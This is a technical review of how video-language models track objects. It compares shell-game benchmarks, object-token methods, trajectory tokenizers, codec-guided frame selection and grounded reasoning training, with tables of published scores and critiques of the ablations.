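They taught the model to combine the two. In one example, the model must track the queen and give its final position. It writes 25 positions, using coordinates from 0 to 1,000. The horizontal coordinate starts at 745 and ends at 247, and the model then answers "left".

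The training set had 300 examples, 200 for cups and 100 for cards, and contained no video. Each example was a synthetic path, based on the paths Molmo2 writes for real videos, followed by an answer. Liu and Lee trained the model only on the answer. This left its tracking largely unchanged and taught it to convert the end of a path into a position. Training took about three minutes on one processor and raised the score from about a third to 92 per cent on cups and 90 per cent on cards.

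The base model's score of about a third greatly understated its ability to follow identical cups. It could follow them quite well when it wrote down their positions, but it didn't use that ability when answering an ordinary question. The comparison with the other 15 models is less informative, because Liu and Lee gave none of them the same opportunity.

The model's remaining errors usually came from confusing two identical objects, and the confusion appeared as a sudden jump in the written path. In one case, the path skipped more than three seconds and resumed on the wrong card. These errors are easy to diagnose because the answer follows directly from the last coordinate. Gemini's answer also follows from its description of a swap as "left with middle", but that description leaves out exactly where each cup was and when.

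*Molmo2-SGCoT*, the published description of the model, says that Liu and Lee had not evaluated it on other tracking tasks. Later studies have done so, with mixed results:

| Test | Molmo2-8B | Molmo2 with written paths | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VET-Bench, cups | 30 | 92 | 33 |
| Cup games with 16 swaps | 31 | 70 | 33 |
| Cohen and Mooney's shell game in pictures | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| Real cup games (107 clips) | 34 | 33 | 33 |
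| TOC-Bench | 32 | 39 | 30 |

The second and third rows come from *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* and the last two from *Ask About the Right Moment*. The drop to 70 per cent on longer games is roughly what the model's original error rate would produce. If each swap carries the same risk of confusing two cups, a success rate of 92 per cent after five swaps would fall to about 78 per cent after sixteen.

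Cohen and Mooney's picture version shows each swap as a single still picture, so the model has no path to write down. In the real games, the model has been trained to read a low coordinate as "left", which is wrong if the person faces the camera and the ball ends up at one side. These results show that the remedy doesn't transfer to such games, but not whether the model fails at the tracking or at the final step.

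TOC-Bench is the only test here that goes beyond hidden objects in shuffling games. It uses real videos, with questions such as how often an object disappears or when it comes back. The seven-point gain suggests that writing out paths has some use beyond shuffling games, though most of the model's answers were still wrong.

### Newer models

The strongest models now score well above the near-chance results of early 2026. *Ask About the Right Moment* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 94 per cent on cups and 96 per cent on cards, while GPT-6.1 scored 100 per cent on both. On the 107 real cup games, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2 per cent and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5 per cent.

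Those real clips were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model could have memorised the answers. To check this, Yang and colleagues mirrored the videos and changed the answers to match. On the 103 clips where this was possible, GPT-6.1 scored 91.3 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent on the originals. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the model's high score.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 could both reason before answering. GPT-5.5 used an average of 2,740 reasoning tokens per real cup game, and GPT-6.1 used only 125. Molmo2 needs about 370 tokens to write a path for a 12-second video, so GPT-6.1 was probably not writing out coordinates in the same way. However, 125 tokens is enough to list a few swaps, and Yang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6.1 with its reasoning turned off.

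*Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* does make that comparison for the slightly older GPT-6 Sol. The table also includes Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned on shell games and RecurrentVLM, which is the same model with a connection that carries information forward through the video. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Output before the answer | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps |
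|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | None | 30 | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Reasoning | 84 | 92 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reasoning | 96 | 100 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | None | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| RecurrentVLM | None | 100 | 100 | 91 |

GPT-6 Sol did no better than guessing without reasoning but answered most questions correctly with it, which is good evidence that intermediate steps help a general model. Reasoning wasn't always enough, since Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance with 16 swaps. The theorem can't explain that failure because the games still had only three cups.

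### Tracking the ball inside the model

The fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B answered every VET-Bench question correctly with a single token, which shows that a model can solve short games without writing anything first. Unlike Liu and Lee, whose attempt failed, Ye and colleagues trained the model to name the ball's position after every quarter of a second of video, as well as at the end. It needed this intermediate training, but at test time it gave only the final answer. When Ye and colleagues removed the intermediate positions from RecurrentVLM's training, that model scored 36 per cent on VET-Bench, close to chance.

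Without the recurrent connection, the model trained on cup games with up to eight swaps and did little better than guessing with 16. Probes on the picture version suggest that it ran out of layers. The ball's position first became readable about one attention layer deeper for every two swaps, so after about ten swaps there were no layers left. The method the model had learned used more layers than necessary, since combining the swaps in pairs, as in the proof, would have taken only eight rounds for 256 swaps.

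In RecurrentVLM, a probe could read the ball's position from the features after the fourth attention layer throughout games of 100 swaps, with an average accuracy of about 95 per cent. When Ye and colleagues copied the stored state from one game into another halfway through, the model's later answers matched the source game in 98 per cent of cases. The features therefore contained the position, and the model used it to answer.

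They also tested five cups, the smallest number to which the theorem applies. With extra training on picture games of up to 30 swaps, both models scored at least 90 per cent within that range. At 50 swaps, the version without recurrence scored between 20 and 44 per cent across their games with three and five cups, while RecurrentVLM scored at least 87 per cent. This is compatible with the theorem, under which a fixed network can succeed up to some length but not at every length.

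After fine-tuning on the Perception Test, RecurrentVLM, which carries the latest state forward, scored 1.8 points lower overall than the ordinary version and 7.7 points lower on questions about the order of events. It did better on several kinds of questions about the state of things after an action. Ye and colleagues conclude that the recurrent connection preserves the current state but retains less earlier detail.

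### The three meanings of "without grounding"

Models can track identical objects without grounding, if "without grounding" means that the input contains no object information. GPT-6.1, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, and Molmo2 when it wrote out paths all received plain frames and a question, and each solved most or all of the short games.

If "without writing out their paths" means that the model writes no object information, the answer depends on the model and the length of the game. Specially trained models can answer directly for short games, and RecurrentVLM can do so for long ones. GPT-6 Sol couldn't answer directly and needed to reason first. Assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, an ordinary transformer would need some form of intermediate step to track five or more identical objects in videos of unlimited length, but that step could be a recurrent state that never appears in the output.

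None of these results supports the claim if it means that the model has no internal representation of individual objects. RecurrentVLM clearly represents where the ball is. Even a perfect score on three cups doesn't show that the other models do, because a model could in principle name each swap and compute the alternating sum without representing which cup holds the ball.

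## Whether adding object information to the input helps

If a model confuses objects in plain frames, another system could find the objects first and add them to the model's input. Wu and colleagues took this approach with GO-Tokenizer, a module that gives an existing video-language model one extra token for each detected object. Before building it, they measured how much correct object information would help and how quickly errors would undo the benefit.

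### What correct object lists added

In the oracle test, object lists from human annotators improved LITA-13B's temporal localisation. The overlap between two time spans is the time they share divided by the total time they cover. If an event lasts from second 20 to second 40 and the model answers 10 to 30, the two spans share 10 of the 30 seconds they cover, which scores 33 out of 100. The last column gives the percentage of answers with an overlap score of at least 50.

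| Object information in the prompt | Average overlap | Answers with an overlap of at least 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.04 | 18.78 |
| Names | 23.65 | 18.08 |
| Names and times | 26.47 | 20.47 |
| Names, times and boxes | 27.63 | 23.71 |

Adding times produced most of the gain in average overlap. In the last column, adding boxes raised the score by 3.2 points and adding times raised it by 2.4, while adding names alone slightly lowered it.

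The times may have been clues to the answer, because the annotators' labels come from ActivityNet-Entities, a dataset that links descriptions of events to objects in the video. The few labelled frames therefore probably fall within events that someone had described. Suppose a two-minute video has labelled frames at 8, 47, 55 and 103 seconds, and a dog appears in the middle two. If the question is when the dog gets a bath, roughly 47 to 55 seconds would be a good guess, even without the video.

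In a later experiment that serves as a rough check, Wu and colleagues ran an object detector on evenly spaced frames, whose times contain no such hint, and put the detected names, times and boxes in the prompt. The gain from the oracle test disappeared. The average overlap of the published LITA went from 28.28 to 28.07, and that of a version fine-tuned on the same kind of videos without object information went from 28.72 to 28.82.

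Detector errors could also explain this, but probably not all of it. When half the names in the correct lists were replaced with wrong ones, LITA still gained 1.6 points. The comparison isn't exact, because a detector also misses objects and the second experiment used a larger set of questions. A cleaner test would give LITA only the times of the labelled frames, or correct boxes on evenly spaced frames.

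### Wrong names and shifted boxes

Wu and colleagues imitated detector errors by replacing some of the correct names with random ones or moving the boxes by a percentage of the frame's height and width.

| Change to the correct lists | Average overlap | Answers with an overlap of at least 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.63 | 23.71 |
| 10% of names wrong | 27.07 | 23.25 |
| 20% of names wrong | 25.89 | 22.63 |
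| 50% of names wrong | 24.63 | 20.13 |
| Boxes shifted by 1% | 27.37 | 21.13 |
| Boxes shifted by 2% | 26.42 | 19.01 |
| Boxes shifted by 5% | 24.71 | 17.14 |

With a 5 per cent shift, 17.14 per cent of answers reached an overlap of 50 per cent, fewer than the 18.78 per cent with no object information. The difference is at most four questions, since the full test set has 229 questions. The fall from 23.71 per cent is more convincing. Leaving the boxes out gave 20.47 per cent, so LITA did better with no boxes than with boxes shifted by 2 per cent or more.

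Shifting a box should matter more for small objects than for large ones. In a full high-definition frame, a shift of 5 per cent of the frame's width is 96 pixels, so the box for a cup 100 pixels wide would miss the cup almost entirely. The same shift would hardly matter for a person who fills half the frame.

Object lists are also long. Each object takes about 42 tokens, and Wu and colleagues put the total at around 1,425 extra tokens per video.

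### One token per object

GO-Tokenizer replaces the description of each object with a single vector. In use, a detector processes eight evenly spaced frames and keeps up to five objects in each, which gives at most 40 object tokens. The module builds each token in three steps:

1. The visual network of the detector YOLO-World turns frame Vᵢ into a grid of features, Φ(Vᵢ). GO-Tokenizer adds a learned vector to each cell to record its position, giving Fᵢ = Φ(Vᵢ) + P.
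2. It averages all the cells that the object's box bⱼ covers, so hⱼ = average of Fᵢ inside bⱼ. The average contains information about the object's position as well as its appearance.
3. A learned matrix W converts the average into the language model's token format, and a vector qᵢ adds the time of the frame, giving oⱼ = Wᵀhⱼ + qᵢ.

The language model then receives the ordinary video tokens, the object tokens and the question. Wu and colleagues trained P, W and q together with a small set of added weights in the language model. They used the annotators' boxes for training and a detector's boxes for testing.

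This design should be less sensitive to detection errors. In one cooking video, YOLO-World wrongly detected a crawfish in a chicken stir-fry. A written list would give the model the word "crawfish", whereas GO-Tokenizer gives it only the visual features inside the box. Averaging those features also reduces the effect of small box errors, because most of the same cells remain inside.

However, the tokens don't link an object in one frame to the same object in the next. If a cup appears in all eight frames, the language model receives eight separate tokens and has to infer that they represent the same cup.

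Wu and colleagues tested the tokens on LITA and on TimeChat, a model with about 7 billion parameters. LITA had to locate events and explain its answers. TimeChat had to find and describe the steps in cooking videos from a dataset it had not trained on. F1 measures how well its time spans matched the correct ones, and CIDEr measures how closely its descriptions matched human ones. All the versions below were fine-tuned on the same collection of everyday videos.

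| Version | LITA, average overlap | LITA, explanation score | TimeChat, F1 | TimeChat, CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 28.72 | 54.7 | 11.3 | 3.4 |
| Object text added at test time | 28.82 | 55.6 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| Object text in training and testing | 30.05 | 55.5 | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| Object tokens in training and testing | 31.52 | 59.0 | 18.5 | 3.9 |

Object tokens did best on every measure. On LITA, training with text produced nearly half of the gain in overlap, so part of the benefit came from learning to use object information and part from the compact format. If the labelled frames do reveal event times, the tokens helped even though training also taught the model to use a cue that was missing at test time.

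On TimeChat, text giving only object names reached an F1 of 16.2 at four tokens per object, and names with times reached 16.8. Adding boxes lowered F1 to 13.0. Much of the improvement in finding cooking steps therefore didn't require boxes in the text, although every text version made the descriptions worse. The CIDEr score of 3.9 for object tokens is still very low.

These comparisons don't show how much the object information itself helps, because the object tokens also add features from a second visual network, and their training used box annotations that the video-only version wasn't trained on. Taking the same number of tokens from randomly placed boxes would show how much of the gain depends on the boxes enclosing objects.

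### Text, marks and trajectories

*Understanding Long Videos with Multimodal Language Models* (Ranasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system can also add object information as text, without any training. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 lists the objects in eight frames, a detector searches 16 frames for them, and a tracker links the detections. The prompt then includes the objects' names, average positions and sizes, and paths through the video. In one example, a dish moves from (0.55, 0.62) to (0.11, 0.65), with coordinates given as fractions of the frame's width and height. The paths list positions in order but don't include times.

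The answering model also receives the middle frame of the video. The object facts added about half a second per question, and the prompts averaged 1,124 tokens, compared with 1,940 for the caption-based system LLoVi.

In another approach, the user chooses the object. *Object-centric Video Question Answering with Visual Grounding and Referring* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RGA3, a model that accepts a question together with a mark on one frame, such as a box, an arrow or a scribble. Its STOM component tracks points around the centre of the mark forwards and backwards through the video, then draws a transparent mark at the new position in each frame. The marks are part of the picture, so they need no extra tokens. STOM takes about half a second per video.

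With this system, someone could circle Anna's cup and ask what happened to it, so the model wouldn't have to work out which cup they meant. But point trackers rely on continuous motion, so STOM would probably lose the cup when the film cut to the next room.

*VideoOrion* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2024) condenses an object's whole history into one token. It uses separate models to detect, outline and track objects, then averages the visual features inside each outline and averages the results over all the frames. It adds up to 64 object tokens to 576 ordinary ones, and the extra processing raised the time per video by 38.5 per cent, from 8.3 to 11.5 seconds.

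Averaging over frames discards their order, so a cup that moved left and a cup that moved right could end up with similar tokens. Feng and colleagues expected a network designed for sequences to do better, but its average score was slightly lower.

*Slot-VLM* (2024) needs no outside detector. It uses slot attention, which divides features among a small set of vectors, called slots, that can learn to represent separate objects. One branch finds object slots in each of a few detailed frames. The other takes many coarse frames and groups the features at each position over time into event slots. The object slots come from each frame separately, so the language model again has to match them across frames.

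*One Trajectory, One Token* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the usual patches with tracked regions. Its model, TrajViT, divides the whole picture into objects, parts of objects and background, then tracks each region over time. Each tracked region becomes one token that combines its appearance and the positions of its box. This reduced the number of tokens by a factor of ten on average. But the tracking is slow, and TrajViT ran faster than an ordinary video transformer only on inputs of more than 64 frames.

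### Gains on general and long-video questions

Wu and colleagues tested GO-Tokenizer on finding and describing events. The next table shows the other systems' accuracy, in percent, on broader sets of questions. EgoSchema uses three-minute first-person videos, while LongVideoBench and MLVU include much longer ones.

| System | Benchmark | Without objects | With objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranasinghe and colleagues, one frame | EgoSchema, 500 videos | 55.8 | 60.3 |
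| Ranasinghe and colleagues, one frame | EgoSchema, 5,031 videos | 36.4 | 37.6 |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues, with LVNet | EgoSchema, 5,031 videos | 61.1 | 61.3 |
| Ranasinghe and colleagues, with Phi-3-Vision | LongVideoBench | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| Feng and colleagues | EgoSchema | 41.3 | 44.5 |
| Feng and colleagues | Video-MME | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Video-MME | 28.9 | 32.0 |
| Zheng and colleagues | MLVU | 19.2 | 32.2 |

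Adding object text raised the score by 4.5 points on the small EgoSchema set but by only 1.2 on the full set, whose result is more reliable. The wording of the prompt can have a much larger effect. Ranasinghe and colleagues report that slight changes in wording made accuracy on NExT-QA vary between 35 and 55 per cent.

The basic model, LLaVA-1.5, was also unusually likely to benefit from object text. It had no training on video, and its score on the small EgoSchema set fell from 55.8 to 40.2 when it received 32 frames instead of one. Object text gave it information about the rest of the video that it couldn't get from extra frames. LVNet, a much stronger system, gained only 0.2 points. Similarly, ObjectMLLM's boxes added little on real videos once the model had proper video training.

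Object paths helped more when the task depended on motion. On Something-Something V2, which has 174 action categories defined largely by how objects move, adding paths doubled accuracy from 3.6 to 7.2 per cent. This is still very low, though above the 0.6 per cent expected from guessing.

The most prominent comparison for *VideoOrion* greatly overstates the benefit of adding object information. *VideoOrion* beat VideoLLaMA2, which has the same design for ordinary video tokens, by 14.6 points on EgoSchema, but the gap was only 3.2 points when Feng and colleagues trained both designs on the same data. The object branch still used at least 64 frames while the ordinary branch used eight, so even the smaller gain may partly come from covering more of the video.

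The gain on EgoSchema also depended on the number of object tokens. The score fell to 40.9 with 32 object tokens instead of 64, and to 40.2 with 80. Both scores are lower than the one without objects, although the average over four benchmarks was still higher than without them. On Perception Test, object tokens alone scored 43.3, almost the same as the 43.6 for ordinary tokens, even though there were at least nine times as many ordinary tokens. Object tokens can therefore summarize a video efficiently even when adding them to the ordinary tokens helps little.

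TrajViT's 13-point gain on MLVU is the largest in the table, but the models with TrajViT and with ordinary patches were both weak. On Video-MME, where guessing would score 25 per cent, the model with ordinary patches scored 28.9. On TempCompass, which tests basic temporal questions, the gains were only 0.5 to 1.5 points. TrajViT may also help less with more training data, since *TrajTok* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrajViT's advantage over ordinary patches shrank substantially between 1 million and 8 million training videos.

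*TrajTok* provides the best evidence of a gain on long videos. It learns to group visual features into trajectories, and Zheng and colleagues placed it between a standard image encoder and Qwen3-4B. With 128 frames, the resulting model scored 8.8 points higher on LongVideoBench and 5.4 higher on LVBench than a version with ordinary 3 × 3 pooling and 32 frames. More frames alone don't explain the gain, because a second version with 128 frames and much coarser pooling did no better than the 32-frame version on most long-video benchmarks. This second version used about as many tokens as the trajectory model. On short videos, trajectories raised some scores and lowered others.

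It is less clear that following objects explains the gain. *TrajTok* processes frames in groups of 16, so no token follows an object from one group to the next. In an hour-long video with 128 frames, each group covers about seven and a half minutes, with 28 seconds between frames. The tokens may help mainly by summarising each stretch of video compactly.

The marks RGA3 uses are hard to apply to general questions, which come without them, so something would first have to decide which object matters. Wang and colleagues also limited the model to 16 frames. Without marks, it scored 72.5 per cent on LongVideoBench clips of 8 to 15 seconds and 46.3 per cent on videos of 15 minutes to an hour. In one failure on a marked video, the 16 frames did not include the moment when one man reported something to another, and the model made up a reason for the second man's anger.

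### When the detector is wrong

A detector or tracker can miss an object, misplace it or confuse it with another one. The error then becomes part of the input, and the language model may be unable to recognise it. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the effect of these errors.

Ranasinghe and colleagues use the detector to check the captioning model, LLaVA-1.5. If LLaVA-1.5 lists an object that the detector can't find in any frame, the system drops it from the lists of positions and paths. This removes objects that LLaVA-1.5 invented, but it would also remove real objects that the detector missed.

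Feng and colleagues rely on the ordinary video tokens as a backup. In one video, their tracking system missed a box in someone's hand, but the model still identified the action from the rest of the scene. TrajViT has no separate patch tokens, but its regions cover the whole frame, so an overlooked object would probably become part of a neighbouring token instead of disappearing.

*TrajTok* trains the component that divides up the video together with the rest of the model, so it can learn divisions that suit the task. When Zheng and colleagues increased the resolution of its outlines, they became more accurate, but the score for matching videos with captions barely changed (22.1 against 22.0). Rough outlines are therefore enough for that task, but they may not be for questions about very small objects, which *TrajTok* sometimes misses. It also learned from outlines that TrajViT's detector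 and tracker produced, so their errors can still affect it.

The tests of RGA3 suggest that tracking errors aren't always the main problem. On one set of questions about marked objects, using STOM to carry the marks across frames raised the model's score from 72.2 to 74.0 per cent, and using correct outlines instead raised it only to 75.1. On VideoInfer, a harder set that Wang and colleagues wrote, the tracked marks raised the score from 43.6 to 46.7, but correct outlines raised it only to 44.8. Perhaps the model had become used to the marks STOM draws.

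None of these remedies deals well with mistaken identity. TrajViT sometimes splits one object into two trajectories. Zheng and colleagues found that this seldom hurt, because it often happened when the object's appearance had changed a lot and a new token could be useful. That may be true for recognising an action or matching a caption, but in the question about Anna's cup, a split when she puts on her coat would place pouring the coffee and putting the cup in the sink in different trajectories, as if two women had done them.

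The opposite error, mixing two objects in one track, may be worse. If a tracker swaps two identical cups and the system averages each track into one token, each token combines the histories of both cups, and the language model can't separate them. GO-Tokenizer avoids this because it doesn't match objects across frames at all and instead keeps a token for each frame.

Correct tracking doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In one of *VideoOrion*'s failures, the system correctly tracked a moving green cylinder, but the model answered that no cylinders were moving. Feng and colleagues found that the model had given more attention to the token for a stationary grey cylinder. They could see this because each cylinder had its own token.

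## Whether training models to point, track and look closer helps

Developers can train a model to find objects instead of adding them to its input. Clark and colleagues did this on a large scale with Molmo2, and other teams have rewarded models for naming the objects that each step of an answer relies on. Such training usually improves the skill it targets, but it is harder to tell whether the skill carries over to questions about whole videos, because a model trained on points or boxes also gets extra data. A fair test would compare that model with a copy given the same amount of training on the same videos without the object labels.

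### Learning to point and track

Molmo2's pointing data contains over 650,000 queries about 280,000 videos. A language model wrote the queries from video captions, and annotators then found the right frame for each query and clicked on the object or event. For the tracking data, annotators took clips in which the objects already had outlines or boxes and wrote queries that applied to only some of those objects.

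In the main fine-tuning stage, 13.6 per cent of the examples are for video pointing, 13.6 per cent for video tracking and 9.1 per cent for image pointing. More than a third of the examples therefore train the model to locate things, twice the share of questions about videos.

The next table compares the resulting model with two others. F1 combines the share of a model's points that land on the right objects with the share of the right objects it finds. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

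| Test | Molmo2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing in videos (F1) | 38.4 | 1.5 | 20.0 |
| Tracking (F1) | 57.1 | 18.0 | 32.2 |
| Counting in videos | 35.5 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| Questions on short videos, six benchmarks | 69.9 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| Questions on long videos, seven benchmarks | 64.1 | 63.5 | 78.8 |

Molmo2 is far better than Qwen3-VL at pointing and tracking, but the comparison favours it because the other models had to learn the output format from the prompt. On ordinary questions, its lead shrinks to 4.6 points for short videos and 0.6 for long ones. Pointing may explain little of the short-video lead. Nearly two thirds of that lead comes from NExT-QA, Perception Test and MotionBench, and Molmo2's training data includes questions from all three.

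Molmo2-8B's tracking F1 was 82.0 for animals but only 53.3 for sports and 47.9 for people, so it was much less reliable in the kind of scene where a model is most likely to confuse one person with another.

The ablation closest to a fair test removed image pointing from the first training stage. The average score fell from 66.8 to 65.9 on video questions and from 80.9 to 80.1 on image questions. Clark and colleagues suggest that a model that already knows how to point can learn more about other tasks during fine-tuning. But the model without early pointing practice later trained on pointing images at twice the usual rate, so the experiment only measures the effect of learning to point earlier.

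There is better evidence that pointing helps with counting. A 4-billion-parameter version scored 34.5 per cent when it pointed to each object before giving the total, and 28.1 when it gave the total directly. On a second set of counting questions, the two methods scored almost the same (61.5 and 61.3). Pointing seems to help most when there are many objects, because the list of points serves as a tally. With up to five objects, Molmo2-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both scored about 64 per cent, but with 15 to 20 objects Molmo2 scored 25.7 and Qwen3-VL 6.8.

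For general questions, training on detailed captions may be just as useful as training on pointing and tracking data. When Clark and colleagues added their captions, which contain no coordinates, to a small model's training on existing video datasets, its average on video questions rose from 62.9 to 65.3.

### Using the motion stored in a video file

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (An, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed which parts of a video reach the model, using information already in the video file. To save space, video compression software (a codec) stores only some frames in full. It describes the others by how blocks of pixels have moved since a nearby frame, with a correction for whatever the movement doesn't explain. A sudden action needs far more of this data than a still scene does.

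The method works in three steps:

1. It cuts the video into groups that contain roughly equal amounts of change data, within limits on their length.
2. It keeps one full frame from each group. In the other frames, it scores each small block by how much it moved and how much correction it needed.
3. It packs the highest-scoring blocks from different frames into composite pictures and records where and when each block appeared.

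As an invented example, a ten-second clip might have 2, 2, 2, 2, 14, 16, 10, 2, 5 and 5 kilobytes of change data in successive seconds. The total is 60, so with three groups the quota is 20 kilobytes each. The first group reaches it after five seconds and the second after two, leaving three seconds for the last. The two busy seconds in the second group get as many tokens as the previous five, four of which were quiet.

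*Video Codec-Guided Training-Free Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026) describes several related models, including AdaCodec, which gives full visual tokens to frames that are hard to predict and compact ones to the rest. The codec records that a block of pixels moved, but not which object the block belongs to, so it does not provide object boxes or tracks. When the camera turns, it records motion across the whole picture, even if the objects are still.

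An and colleagues ran a controlled test of the method by giving the same trained model either composite pictures or evenly spaced frames of the same total size. The table shows the scores on JumpScore (their own benchmark) and the average over three temporal localisation benchmarks. JumpScore requires the model to list the time of every jump in videos of people skipping rope.

| Size of input, in frames | JumpScore, even frames | JumpScore, codec | Localisation, even frames | Localisation, codec |
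|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5 | 39.4 | 13.9 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 46.9 | 33.7 | 47.7 |
| 64 | 39.9 | 71.3 | 54.7 | 54.9 |

The codec input helped the model a lot in finding ordinary events when it had few frames, but did not help at all when it had 64. Almost all of the 9.7-point average gain that An and colleagues report comes from the inputs with fewer frames.

On JumpScore the advantage grew instead, but those scores need careful interpretation. The clips mostly last between 30 and 90 seconds, with a jump about every 0.4 seconds, so a model given four frames can't have seen the individual jumps. It still scored 32.5. Two of the benchmark's three tolerances are at least 0.2 seconds, so at those tolerances almost any time in a steady series of jumps is close enough to a jump to count. A model can therefore get a good part of the score by listing evenly spaced times at about the right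 rate.

The gains on questions about long videos were small, averaging 1.7 points on LVBench and 2.6 on VideoEval-Pro. An and colleagues also report a gain of 1.2 points on the long videos in Video-MME. However, their scores there for evenly spaced frames are identical to those they give elsewhere for a different baseline, so one set of scores is probably mislabelled.

Broken down by skill, the codec input helped with counting and the order of events, while evenly spaced frames did better on the paths and properties of movements and on interactions between two people. Although the codec input is chosen for its motion, it can make a moving object harder to follow. An and colleagues explain that following a path takes continuous observation, which the composite pictures break up.

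LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B beats Qwen3-VL-8B by an average of 4.3 points on 18 video benchmarks, but the lead comes from only six of them. JumpScore alone contributes more than half, and the rest comes from three benchmarks of temporal localisation and two of spatial reasoning. On the other 12, which contain more general questions, LLaVA-OneVision-2 is 0.6 points behind on average.

The model was also trained on Molmo2's pointing and tracking data. It scored 48.0 on tracking, compared with 32.4 for Qwen3-VL. An and colleagues credit this data as one of many factors behind the gain in spatial reasoning, but their controlled comparison isolates only the effect of the codec input.

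### Reasoning that cites objects

Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open-o3-Video*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give an object's name, a box around it and a time whenever its reasoning relies on something in the video. If asked about Anna's cup, such a model would have to say where the cup was when she put it down, which a reader could check against the video.

The model first copied about 30,000 worked examples, 5,900 of which have newly made labels for both time and place. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those labels, and Qwen2.5-VL checked them by answering whether each box contained the object it was supposed to. Reinforcement learning on about 36,000 examples followed, with a reward that adds up four parts:

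- **Answer.** A correct multiple-choice answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Other kinds of task earn partial credit.
- **Time.** For examples with labelled moments, each time the model cites earns exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the nearest labelled moment and σ sets how strict the scoring is.
- **Box.** Each cited box earns its overlap with the correct one, but only if the cited time is close enough to a labelled moment.
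- **Format.** Reasoning with objects, boxes and times in the required form earns 1. Reasoning and an answer without them earn 0.5.

The time and box parts of the reward are averaged over all the moments the model cites. Boxes earn no reward until the times are roughly right, so Meng and colleagues start with a large σ, which tolerates bigger timing errors, and shrink it during training. For example, a time three seconds off earns 0.32 with a σ of two seconds, which is enough to learn from, but only 0.01 with a σ of one second.

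Because the parts of the reward are added together, the answer does not have to depend on the evidence. The model earns credit for accurate boxes even if its answer is wrong, and for a correct answer even if it could have reached it without the boxes.

The gains were largest on V-STAR, a benchmark with questions about what happened, when and where. Accuracy on the "what" questions rose from 33.5 to 61.0 per cent, and the overall score rose from 19.3 to 33.7. On more general benchmarks, Meng and colleagues compared their model with the original model and with two 7-billion-parameter models that reason only in words. TVGBench tests temporal localisation.

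| Model | Video-MME | Video-MME, long videos | WorldSense | LongVideo-Reason | TVGBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.4 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 59.3 | 16.3 |
| Video-R1 (words only) | 61.4 | 50.6 | 35.5 | 68.9 | 9.6 |
| VideoRFT (words only) | 59.8 | 50.7 | 38.2 | 69.4 | 14.3 |
| Open-o3-Video | 63.6 | 54.9 | 37.5 | 69.4 | 20.8 |

VideoRFT reached the same score on LongVideo-Reason without citing objects, so the ten-point gain there doesn't come from citing them. The best evidence for transfer is the four-point gain on Video-MME's long videos, which neither of the other models shows. But the three models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

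Meng and colleagues also trained a version without the examples that label both time and place. It scored 28.3 on V-STAR, so 9 points of the 14.4-point gain came from the rest of the training and 5.4 from those examples. They did not replace the examples they removed, so the 5.4 points could partly reflect the full version's larger training set. V-STAR also tests exactly the skill that the examples teach.

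Removing the two frames closest to each cited moment lowered accuracy on 150 Video-MME questions from 68.7 to 66.0 per cent. Removing the same number of frames at random lowered it to 68.0 per cent, a difference of three questions between the two conditions. The small drop could mean that the cited moments hardly mattered, or that they were useful but other frames contained the same information, as is usually the case in long videos.

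### Searching for the right object

Open-o3-Video writes its evidence in a single pass. *Chain-of-Glimpse* (Wu, Zha and colleagues, 2026) uses a search to produce better training examples. A detector lists the objects in each frame, and each reasoning step selects one of them. The steps must move forward in time, but the search can abandon a line of reasoning and start another.

At each step the search picks the object with the highest value of

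Q + λP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the lines of reasoning that have gone through that object so far, and P is the model's estimate of how promising the object is. The search has visited the object n times and all the candidates a total of N times, and λ controls how much the search explores.

Suppose λ is 1 and the search has tried Beth's cup eight times, with an average value of 0.6, and Anna's once, with a value of 0.5. If P is 0.5 for Beth's cup and 0.3 for Anna's, the scores are 0.6 + 0.5 × 3/9 = 0.77 and 0.5 + 0.3 × 3/2 = 0.95. The search tries Anna's cup next, even though Beth's has the higher average so far. This is meant to stop the model from settling on whatever stands out most.

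GPT-4o proposes the reasoning steps during the search. Wu, Zha and colleagues discard lines of reasoning that lead to a wrong answer and train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate the best of the rest. They then use reinforcement learning, with a reward for the answer plus half the average reward for the quality of the evidence.

The trained model improved on every general benchmark reported, by 3.6 points on NExT-QA, 2.2 on EgoSchema, 1.9 on CG-Bench, 1.5 on VRBench and 1.1 on STAR. Some of these benchmarks differ a lot from the training data, so this is broader evidence of transfer than Molmo2 or LLaVA-OneVision-2 provides. The gain on NExT-QA was much larger for videos of at least 1,000 frames (from 77.9 to 84.2 per cent) than for shorter ones (from 81.2 to 82.4 per cent).

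Their ablation comes closer than the others to separating the objects from the extra training:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NExT-QA | Video-Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7 | 38.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in words | 80.4 | 38.6 |
| Objects chosen at random | 79.7 | 38.8 |
| Objects chosen greedily | 80.9 | 39.1 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, without the search | 81.4 | 40.6 |
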